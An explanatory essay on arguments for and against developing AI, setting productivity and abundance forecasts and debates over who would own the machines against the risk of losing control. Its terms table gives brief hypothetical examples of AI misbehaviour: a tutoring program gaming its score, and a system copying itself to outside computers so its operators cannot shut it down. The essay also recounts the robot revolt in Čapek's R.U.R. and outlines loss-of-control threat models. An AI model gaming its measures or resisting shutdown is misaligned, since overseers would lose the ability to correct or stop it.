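# Productivity gains versus loss of control as arguments for and against developing AI

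## The promise and the danger of machine labour

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Supporters of developing it argue mainly that machine labour will make economies far more productive, and some add that abundance would ease the conflict between owners and workers. Opponents argue that humans may lose control of these systems, or that the systems may turn against them. People were making both the argument about productivity and the argument about control before computers existed.

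In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1923) combined the promise and the danger of machine labour in one plot. He wrote the play in 1920, it opened in Prague early the next year, and its success abroad spread the word "robot", according to the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. An island factory grows artificial workers from a synthetic living substance and sells them. Their designer left out everything that does not contribute to work. One Robot replaces two and a half workmen. It costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and an hour of its labour costs three-quarters of a cent, including food. Prices have already fallen to a third of their old level. When Alquist, the company's builder, objects that every worker in the world will lose their job, the general manager, Harry Domin, agrees. Domin says that within ten years goods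 will have practically no price, poverty will have ended, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

The second act takes place ten years later. By then American workmen have risen against the Robots and smashed them, and people have given the Robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments have since used the Robots as soldiers in a string of wars. The universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more Robots. The factory's chief physiologist, Dr. Gall, has also secretly changed some of the Robots to make them more like people. A Robot organisation forms at Le Havre and issues a manifesto ordering Robots to kill all mankind, spare the factories and railways, and then go back to work. By the epilogue the last human alive is Alquist, whom the Robots have spared because he is a worker.

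In Čapek's play, the promise of plenty is followed by a conflict among people, in which one side arms the machines against the other, and only then do the machines revolt. The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Gall blames his own alterations to the Robots, while Alquist blames profit and progress, and calls the shareholders' dividends the ruin of mankind. Domin, besieged and about to die, regrets nothing, because he wanted to free people from humiliating labour and never cared about the dividends. A play is no evidence of how real machines will behave, and Čapek himself told critics who dwelt on the Robots that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

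### Obedient tools and intelligent slaves

Domin's promise goes back at least to Aristotle. In the first book of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined tools that could do their own work, either on command or by anticipating what was needed. If shuttles wove cloth by themselves, he wrote, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. He was explaining why households needed slaves, but his reasoning also implies the promise of automation, that tools able to work alone would end servitude.

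Aristotle's shuttle has to be clever enough to weave unaided and still do only what the weaver wants. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared the machine's owner to a slaveholder. The slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help with difficult tasks but also subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had in practice run the affairs of less intelligent Roman masters.

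Wiener's second argument did not depend on comparing machines to slaves. Checkers programs that learned from past games could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmers could in principle work out how the programs won, but perhaps only long after the game was over. Wiener thought the same delay would appear wherever machines act faster than people can follow. An owner who does not know what the machine is doing will not know when to switch it off. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier.

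Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces only what someone has put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

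This is a fair answer to the comparison with slaves, which assumes that an intelligent machine would want something for itself. It is a weaker answer to the bottle factory example, in which a machine with no will carries out its instructions exactly and still ruins its owner, because what he specified was not what he wanted. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions could also cause trouble, since a programmer may approve a goal without foreseeing the steps towards it. His account fits present systems less well than those of 1960, because developers now train AI on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules it follows.

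Samuel wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". The later comments concern a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been hopeful about automation, partly because he believed that computers would always remain far simpler than brains. Samuel counted that belief as a mistake. So by 1981 the harm that Wiener predicted had not come, but computers were starting to exceed the limit that had once reassured him.

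Wiener also saw a danger between the plenty and the revolt in Čapek's plot. He warned in 1950 that machines helpless by themselves could still be used by one group of people to control everyone else, in a passage reprinted in *The history of digital ethics* (2025). The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho raises the same concern in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He describes a debate polarized between people who expect superabundance and people who expect an escaped superintelligence (an AI more capable than any human), and he complains that both groups neglect the question of who controls the people who control the AI.

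### The terms of the dispute

Much of the argument depends on a few words that people use loosely in everyday speech. The table defines each word as it is used here and gives an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output per hour worked (labour productivity), or per combined unit of labour and capital (total factor productivity) | A bakery that goes from 20 to 30 loaves per hour of work has raised its labour productivity by half |
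| Labour share | The part of national income that workers receive; the rest goes to owners of capital | If national income is 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60% |
| Class conflict | Conflict between those who live by wages and those who live by ownership, over income, work and power | Dockers strike to keep automated cranes out of a port |
| Misalignment | A system pursues goals that its developers did not intend | A tutoring program learns to ask only easy questions, because its score counts right answers |
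| Loss of control, passive form | People can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them, although the systems do nothing to resist | A country cannot switch off the software that runs its power grid, because no engineer can run the grid without it |
| Loss of control, active form (AI rebellion) | AI systems work against the people who should be directing them | A system copies itself to outside computers so that its operators cannot shut it down |
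| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future | The end of *R.U.R.*; a terrible war from which the survivors can recover does not count |

Productivity can rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose AI doubles a country's income from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers as a group still receive 60, and the owners of capital take the whole gain. So even if a forecast of fast growth is correct, workers may not be better off, and class conflict may not ease.

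Loss of control is the least settled of these terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people could ever regain control. They propose sorting cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They also distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunction", a fault that could cause a loss of control even if the system's goals were right.

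Two people who put the chance of losing control at 5% and at 50% may therefore be thinking of different events rather than disagreeing. Stix and colleagues leave the disempowerment of humans out of their scheme because they consider it too uncertain for their method. The scheme therefore gives little help with passive loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

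### Setting the gain against the danger

The usual way to weigh a gain against a danger is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that the future without advanced AI is worth 100 in some unit of well-being, a future in which AI goes well is worth 126, and an existential catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 126 + 0.1 × 0 = 113.4, which is more than 100. A 30% chance lowers the expected value to 88.2, which is less than the value of not going ahead. The risk cutoff, the probability of catastrophe above which the calculation no longer favours going ahead, is about 21% in this example.

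These numbers are invented, and the cutoff depends heavily on them. If extra income adds little to lives that are already comfortable, success might be worth only 105, which would lower the cutoff to about 5%. The cutoff also depends on whether the sum includes people who are not yet born. Some people reject this way of deciding altogether, arguing that a good average result does not give anyone the right to risk other people's lives without asking them.

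Even if everyone agreed on the values, a further difficulty would remain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds formal models of this trade-off and observes that the gain and the danger are correlated. The worlds in which AI raises living standards most seem to be the ones in which it is most likely to destroy humanity. One plausible reason is that both depend on the same abilities, since a system that can run a research programme without supervision can do much else unsupervised. The way AI is used may also link the two. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to place advanced systems in high-stakes work and to give them wider permissions there, and those permissions are part of what makes a loss of control possible.

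The effect on the calculation can be large. Suppose again that success is worth 126 and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but that both figures are averages over two equally likely cases. In one, AI is a modest technology that raises the value of the future to 102 and carries no danger. In the other, AI is powerful, success is worth 150, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.8 × 126 = 100.8, a narrow case for going ahead. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives (102 + 0.6 × 150) / 2 = 96, a case for holding back. The difference of 4.8 is the covariance of gain and risk. Taking the benefits from one study and the danger from another and multiplying them leaves it out.

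The same figures can be used to estimate the value of finding out early which kind of AI is coming. A society that could go ahead in the modest case and stop in the powerful one would expect 0.5 × 102 + 0.5 × 100 = 101, which is better than either committing to AI or refusing it at the outset. It is unclear whether any society could tell the cases apart in time and then stop, and nobody in Čapek's play manages to.

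The correlation between gain and danger has exceptions. Carvalho describes a path on which AI concentrates wealth and power, human skills decay, and the growth take-off never arrives, so that the danger comes without the gain. Conversely, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins could help medicine a good deal and is unlikely to escape human control. Still, if the correlation generally holds, those who dismiss the danger because AI will remain a limited tool should also give up the largest growth forecasts, and those who expect the boom need a separate reason to believe that such powerful systems will stay under control. Opponents who fear a superhuman AI can hardly maintain that it would be of little economic use.

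These considerations lead to four positions. Supporters of fast development believe that the growth, and perhaps an easing of class conflict, is worth a risk they consider small or manageable. Opponents argue that nobody knows how to keep control of systems more capable than people, and that no increase in output could make up for an existential catastrophe. Sceptics think that AI is a more ordinary technology than either side supposes, and that both the boom and the revolt are exaggerated. A fourth group advocates narrower systems or pacing, which means slowing the most advanced AI development to allow time for safety work. They argue that people can have much of the gain at a far lower risk, either later or from more limited tools.

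## The case for building AI: faster growth

Over long periods living standards follow productivity, and US productivity has been growing slowly. Output per hour of work rose by 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 but by only 1.6% a year afterwards, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, a December 2025 article from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy. After 25 years at the older rate, Americans would be about 19% richer than at the newer one. ITIF hopes for roughly that gain from AI, and many people who build AI or invest in it expect far more.

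### The forecasts

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a 7,000-word essay in defence of AI in June 2023. *Marc Andreessen says we're in a 'freeze-frame moment' with A.I.* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his prediction that productivity growth throughout the economy "will accelerate dramatically". In *Fortune*, Shin (2023) described his vision as a utopia of shared wealth. According to the trade site NAB Amplify, Andreessen argued that AI equals or surpasses electricity and the microchip, and that people therefore have a moral obligation to develop it.

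In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought they might arrive as early as 2026. He guessed that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He was less confident about economic growth, because people and institutions slow an economy down in ways that intelligence cannot easily get around. In a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, he described a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in the developing world, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technologies.

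Amodei has since said that AI could push growth more generally to something like 10 to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's brief *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* The article that the brief covers calls such rates extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei described a possible future with growth of 5 to 10% and unemployment of 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more within the decade.

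His company, Anthropic, has also published economic scenarios in *What will our economic future look like?* In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, though most of that work is still done without it, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work and growth reaches 15% a year. Anthropic thinks this would probably require both self-improving AI and quick adoption by employers.

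The most radical supporters are Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. All three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. The move angered some former allies, and the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor, Fortune reported. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect trillions of digital workers and robots and call a tenfold increase in gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy) a "very conservative estimate" of the result.

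Because growth compounds, these rates lead to very different incomes within a few decades. At 2% a year, income doubles in 35 years and reaches 1.6 times its starting level after 25 years. At 10%, it doubles in about 7 years and reaches 10.8 times its starting level after 25 years. The table gives both figures for other rates.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Income after 25 years (start = 1) | Where the rate comes from |
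|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 | Roughly the usual rate in rich countries |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 | Low end of Amodei's range at Davos |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10.8 | High end of the same range |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 | Anthropic's extreme scenario |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 | Aschenbrenner's forecast |

(Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years at 15% growth, which is slightly too short for a steady rate.) China grew by about 10% a year for some three decades, but it could adopt technology that richer countries had already invented. A country that already uses the best available technology has to invent better technology itself, so anyone who forecasts 10% growth there needs to explain where the new ideas will come from.

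### From cheaper tasks to automated research

When a machine does a task more cheaply than people do, the same output takes fewer hours of work, and the people it frees can produce something else. ITIF argues, for example, that if partly self-driving cars crash less often, most of the 176,000 people who work in American body shops could build houses or mend roads instead. It also argues that replacing workers raises productivity more than assisting them, because replacement frees all of their time.

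Gains of this kind are useful but limited. ITIF cites an MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7% of the labour market. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. By then the economy would be about 13% more productive than otherwise, but growth would return to its old rate unless AI could do more tasks.

Growth stays high for longer if the workforce can expand. A country that doubles its income can soon double its machines and buildings, but not its adult population. Labour is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*. AI would remove that limit, since its owners can run as many copies of a trained system as they have computers for. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil point out that someone with a better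 vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

Two of the three, Erdil and Besiroglu, had quantified this step while they were still at Epoch AI. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be to produce such growth even if technology stopped improving. In their model, the economy invests part of its income in AI workers and part in ordinary capital. Growth passes 30% if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of income that the economy saves.

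Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and priced the hardware needed to match it at about $15,000. At that price, a savings rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, is enough. If an AI worker cost $150,000 instead, the same formula would give growth of only about 6% a year, before allowing for hardware that wears out. They also assume that the software is as efficient as the brain and that each AI worker is as productive as the average American worker.

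The third step is research, which the largest forecasts depend on. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. But ideas have so far come from human researchers, and new ones seem to be getting harder to find. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sytsma, 2025), cites evidence that discoveries per researcher are declining in many fields. Countries therefore have to keep adding researchers to keep technology improving at the same pace, and eventually they run short of people.

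In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that growth accelerated for some 10,000 years because higher output supported more people, who in turn raised output further. This cycle ended in the late nineteenth century, when higher incomes stopped leading to larger populations. If AI can do research, it could restart the cycle, because a richer economy could add researchers by buying more computers.

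In 2018, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out a model of how AI could affect growth. They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation and examined what happens when research is automated too. As machines take over research tasks, the amount of research depends less on population and more on capital, which an economy can increase by investing. Under some conditions, growth then speeds up without limit, which economists call a singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu, who summarise the model, note that it also allows for much slower growth if a few essential tasks are hard to automate and hold back the rest of the economy.

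In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, including the computers that do the work. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. Research improves technology, but with diminishing returns. They take a figure of 0.32 for those returns from a study of the American economy, so doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

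If an economy doubles both its capital and its research, output rises to 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times its old level. Because output has grown by more than the inputs, the economy can fund the next doubling of inputs sooner than it could fund the last one. With human researchers the cycle stalls, because extra income does not produce more of them. This example uses β = 1, but any value above 0.68 is enough for growth to accelerate, because the two exponents then add up to more than 1.

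In mathematical terms, the growth of output, dY/dt, is proportional to Y^c, with c greater than 1. If c is 1.32, for example, each doubling of output takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 16 and the third 12.8, and output in the equation becomes infinite after 100 years. No real economy could do this, so the equation is best read as meaning that growth would accelerate until something outside it intervened, such as a shortage of land or energy, or government action.

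Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for over half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds biology back, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. But he is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them.

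Sytsma simulated the American economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions, one where AI remains a tool that assists people and one where AI agents can be copied and can replace workers and researchers. The economy with agents grew faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median simulation. A minority of simulations with very high growth raised the average. In this model, such high growth required AI to take over almost all research. The economy with agents grew faster by 25 points or more by 2045 where AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce, but partial automation of research brought much smaller gains.

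In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They warned against confidence even in that estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. In 2025, as founders of Mechanize, they called full automation inevitable. The two claims do not strictly conflict, since the later one has no date, but the 2025 essays contain no new model or data on growth that would explain the greater confidence. Almost everyone who makes the larger forecasts also stands to profit from AI. They may still be right, but the earlier, more cautious paper is better evidence.

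### Why supporters accept the danger

None of these calculations accounts for the risk of losing control of AI. Sytsma's scenario with agents assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, so he treats its growth as an upper bound. Supporters need separate reasons to go ahead, and the one they give most often is that delay harms people. Barnett and colleagues expect automated research to produce cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today, some of whom would die waiting if development slowed. They conclude that the benefits of automating all jobs "will likely far exceed the costs", but the only cost they discuss there is that human labour loses its importance. They don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and without that estimate nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

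Supporters add that a world without AI would not be safe either. Andreessen said on a podcast that without AI people would now be panicking about the economy, because shrinking workforces and slow productivity growth would cause it to contract, according to Briefly's *Marc Andreessen says the real crisis isn't AI job losses*. Amodei is more worried about what an authoritarian state could do with a lead in AI, so he wants a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. On this view, a democracy that held back alone would risk falling behind such a state, and the danger from AI itself would remain.

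Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that no one can hold AI back for long. They point out that inventors working separately have often developed the same technology at almost the same time. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Barnett and colleagues also argue that governments have never managed to suppress a technology that gave its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. Human cloning isn't a counterexample, in their view, because it would take decades to bring any competitive benefit. They conclude that AI that replaces workers is coming anyway, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

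The argument that AI is inevitable proves less than it seems to. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and a delay could matter a great deal if developers used it to learn how to control their systems. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects technological determinism altogether and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. Even if AI were inevitable, that wouldn't show that the result is good, so the case for hurrying still rests on the benefits.

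Finally, supporters hold that people can best solve the problem of control while they build. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction. They argue that the book offers little evidence for its title, and they expect safety to keep improving as developers find faults in one generation of AI and correct them in the next. Most engineering works this way, and researchers can hardly study the faults of a system that nobody has built. But the method depends on people noticing faults in time and surviving them, so it is much less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure would also stop people from correcting it.

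Amodei has similar hopes but concludes that the size of the potential benefits is a reason to put more effort into safety. He believes that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks of AI, and he describes the risks as the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future.

### How much growth a society should want

Fast growth would do some harm even if people never lost control of AI. In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026), Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, notes that during the Industrial Revolution average wages in Britain stagnated or fell for at least the last two decades of the eighteenth century. Some economists think typical workers then waited several more decades for their living standards to rise. Meanwhile, people crowded into cities without clean water, and many who lost their jobs struggled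 for years to find others.

Strain thinks a society must first decide on its goal. It might want the fastest possible growth of total output, or incomes that rise quickly without a jump in poverty or long-term unemployment. It must also consider later generations. Many people in the American Rust Belt would probably have preferred slower productivity growth in recent decades, he writes, but everyone alive today benefits because earlier generations did not stop the spread of electricity and mass production. The pace of change matters too, since faster technological progress causes more instability and makes it harder for laid-off workers to find new jobs.

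Strain still firmly favours growth. At 3% a year, the rate at the peak of the 1990s digital boom, American living standards would double in 24 years, compared with 47 years at the 1.5% that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He believes even 5% or 6% growth would clearly be worth the disruption, because rich countries now have welfare systems and widespread education that eighteenth-century Britain lacked. He admits his favourable view of how America handled the last wave of change is controversial.

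Strain's reasoning does not extend easily to the higher forecasts. At 5% annual growth, income doubles in 14 years, which gives many workers time to retrain or reach retirement. At 30%, it doubles in less than three years, and few people could complete a degree before the jobs it prepared them for had changed again. Governments can also respond to the harms Strain weighs after they occur, by paying benefits or funding education, but no government could do either after a permanent loss of control over AI.

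## The case that AI would reduce class conflict

Strain counts disrupted working lives as a cost that growth has to outweigh. Other supporters of AI expect machine labour to end the conflict between workers and owners altogether. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Classes fight because goods are scarce and because some people have to labour for others.
2. Machine labour would make goods plentiful and free people from labouring for anyone else.
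3. Class conflict should therefore fade.

The argument goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Most later writers who developed it added the condition that people must share what the machines produce.

### From Wilde to Altman

In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), Oscar Wilde agreed with the Greeks that civilisation needs slaves, and he wanted machines to be the slaves. They would work in coal mines, clean the streets and run messages on wet days, while people enjoyed their leisure or made beautiful things. But under private ownership, he wrote, a machine that does the work of 500 people leaves them jobless and hungry, while the one man who owns it keeps everything it makes. Wilde therefore wanted everyone to own the machines together. He expected socialism to end class conflict, with machinery making life under socialism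 pleasant.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted, without considering ownership, that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people would then need to work only about fifteen hours a week. He thought the unemployment that machines were causing was temporary. He did see one limit to abundance. People can satisfy their basic needs, but the wish to feel superior to others may have no end, and more output cannot satisfy it for everybody.

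Incomes have since risen about as much as Keynes predicted, yet full-time employees still work more than twice his fifteen hours. Class conflict also didn't fade as people grew richer. British incomes had more than doubled by 1979, when the country lost about 29 million working days to strikes. Anyone who expects AI to reduce class conflict therefore has to explain why the next rise in income would do so when the last one didn't. The usual answer is that AI would also remove the need to work, which earlier machines did not.

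Later writers from opposite ends of politics returned to the question of ownership. In *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976), James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed a national mutual fund that would invest in automated industry and pay every adult citizen a dividend, so that workers who lost their wages would become capitalists. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani expected automation, solar power and asteroid mining to make labour, energy and raw materials extremely cheap. He thought companies would keep such goods artificially scarce to profit from them, so he wanted the state to provide free housing, transport, education and health care. He thought this would take a political movement as well as technology.

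Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote the best-known recent version of this argument in 2021. In the opening of *Moore's Law for Everything*, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, he warned that "even more power will shift from labor to capital" and that most people would end up worse off without new policies. The title refers to the rule that computer chips double in power about every two years. Altman hoped that AI would make everything else cheaper in the same way, because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. Robots could build a house for little more than the cost of renting them, and the rent would be even lower if other robots had made them.

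Altman's example assumes that the buyer already owns the land, which robots cannot make cheaper. He expected companies and land to hold most of the value in such an economy, so he proposed taxing both. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult would receive part of the proceeds. At a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he said, "Make everybody an owner." He doubted that a capitalist society could last if most people owned none of the gains, and said that about half of Americans owned no shares or land. He also told his listeners to take his technological predictions more seriously than his economic ones, which he thought were "probably bad".

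Some recent predictions go further. Elon Musk has predicted a "universal high income" instead of a basic one, and in November 2025 he said that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who argues that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, told Fortune (2026) that capitalism was about economic efficiency, and that extreme abundance might remove the need for it.

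OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI growth, and a four-day week without a pay cut, according to Fortune (2026). It also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI presents these proposals as a starting point for discussion, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". In August it awarded grants to 14 projects by independent organisations to test and develop the ideas (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

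### Who would own the machines

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that an invention that replaces workers raises total income, so the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. But markets don't force them to, and without compensation the losers have good reason to oppose the invention. Korinek and Stiglitz were fairly hopeful that governments could fund this compensation, because part of the gain goes to people who happen to own something that AI makes more valuable, such as land, and taxing that windfall doesn't discourage anyone from inventing.

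Wages might recover without any remedy, but slowly. Berg, Buffie and Zanna modelled automation in a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund and found it good for growth and bad for equality. In the main version of their model, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but the recovery can take generations.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI would remove a check on inequality. A farm with one driver gains little from a second tractor, so as owners accumulate capital, the returns on it fall and drivers' wages rise. If the tractors drive themselves, owners can keep adding them without hiring anybody. Almost all income then goes to capital, and the families that save most and invest best own more of it each year. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on capital could prevent extreme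 inequality, and that countries would have to coordinate it because capital can move abroad.

An example shows how much of the owners' income a government would have to transfer. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then triples output to 300, while the labour share falls to 15%.

| | Workers receive | Owners keep | Transfer, as a share of owners' income |
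|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | None |
| After AI, without a transfer | 45 | 255 | None |
| After AI, with the old wage level restored | 60 | 240 | 6% |
| After AI, with the old labour share restored | 180 | 120 | 53% |

The 6% transfer leaves workers as well off as before and makes owners six times as rich. The 53% transfer makes both groups three times as rich. Owners gain a great deal under either settlement, which is the strongest economic reason to expect a peaceful one. But the two settlements differ by 120, which is more than the whole economy used to produce, so workers and owners would both have more to gain from fighting over the division than they do now.

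Even small shifts in workers' share of national income involve large sums. American employees received 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. Returning to the 1980 share would add about $2 trillion a year to their pay, or $12,000 per employed person, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports a further fall, though the economist Joel Prakken argues that the share, correctly measured, has not declined since ChatGPT launched.

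Defenders of the abundance argument reply that governments can tax capital, build public funds or spread shareholding. At the 2022 seminar William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, praised Altman's aim but explained why wealth taxes are hard to run. If a government taxes shares, private businesses and land, people move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it taxes all wealth, officials have to value every person's assets every year, including things that nobody is selling. Altman answered that companies are easier to tax than people, because a company has a share price. Gale also suggested combining a value-added tax with a universal basic income, which together can favour poorer households more than the income tax does.

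Tax avoidance matters much more for the larger transfer, the one needed to restore the old labour share. If owners in the example could hide three-quarters of their income, the government could still restore the old wage level by taxing the rest at 24%, but even taking all of the rest would not restore the old labour share. A government that can tax only part of the owners' income can therefore prevent workers from becoming poorer, but may be unable to keep them from falling far behind the owners.

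Public ownership avoids some of these problems if the stake is large enough. Under Altman's levy, if the public kept every share, it would own more than 6% of a company after three years and 53% after about 30. Donations from companies would give the public much less. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) describes a plan to start a public wealth fund with donated shares, which industry sources expect to be a stake of 1% to 5%. In the example, even 5% of everything the owners receive is 12.75, less than the 15 that workers need to regain their old wages. Senator Bernie Sanders has instead introduced a bill for a compulsory fund. The donation plan would probably also need approval from Congress, unless the government held the shares through an affiliated body.

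Handing out shares once would not be enough either, because equal holdings become unequal over time. If two families start with the same wealth and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 8%, the first has two and a half times as much after 50 years. Families who have to sell their shares to pay for medical care or a house fall behind faster.

### When the boom makes later workers poorer

These remedies assume that automation leaves a larger income to divide. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) built a model in which better technology can eventually shrink that income. In their 2018 revision, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Machines and code (software) produce goods, while only people can produce certain services, such as prayer. Skilled workers choose between writing code and providing services.

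The stock of code, A, follows the equation A(t) = δ × A(t−1) + z × H(t), where H is the number of people writing code, z is the amount each of them writes, and δ is the fraction of old code still useful a generation later. In the pessimistic simulation, δ jumps from 0 to 0.7. Because new code now lasts, it is worth more, so workers move into coding and wages rise by 7.6%. One generation later, national income peaks at 7.8% above its starting level.

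But the old code goes on working, so the economy needs fewer new coders. The paper describes this as competition with dead programmers. Coders who are no longer needed return to services, where the extra workers push down pay. In the long run, wages are 24.8% lower than before the breakthrough, and the labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%.

Lower wages then reduce output. Young workers' savings pay for the economy's machinery, since old people spend all they have. As wages fall, the young save less, and they spend part of their savings on rights to existing code instead of machines. After six generations there is over 50% more code but 65% less physical capital, and national income ends 4.2% below its starting level. People who were young at the time of the breakthrough are 14.2% better off over their lives, while those born in the long run are 16.5% worse off.

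In the model, everybody works first and owns capital later, so there is no separate class of owners. Wide shareholding therefore does not prevent the decline if each generation spends its wealth before the next can inherit it. Benzell and colleagues recommend taxing the skilled workers who gain from the breakthrough and investing the proceeds, which maintains both the capital stock and wages.

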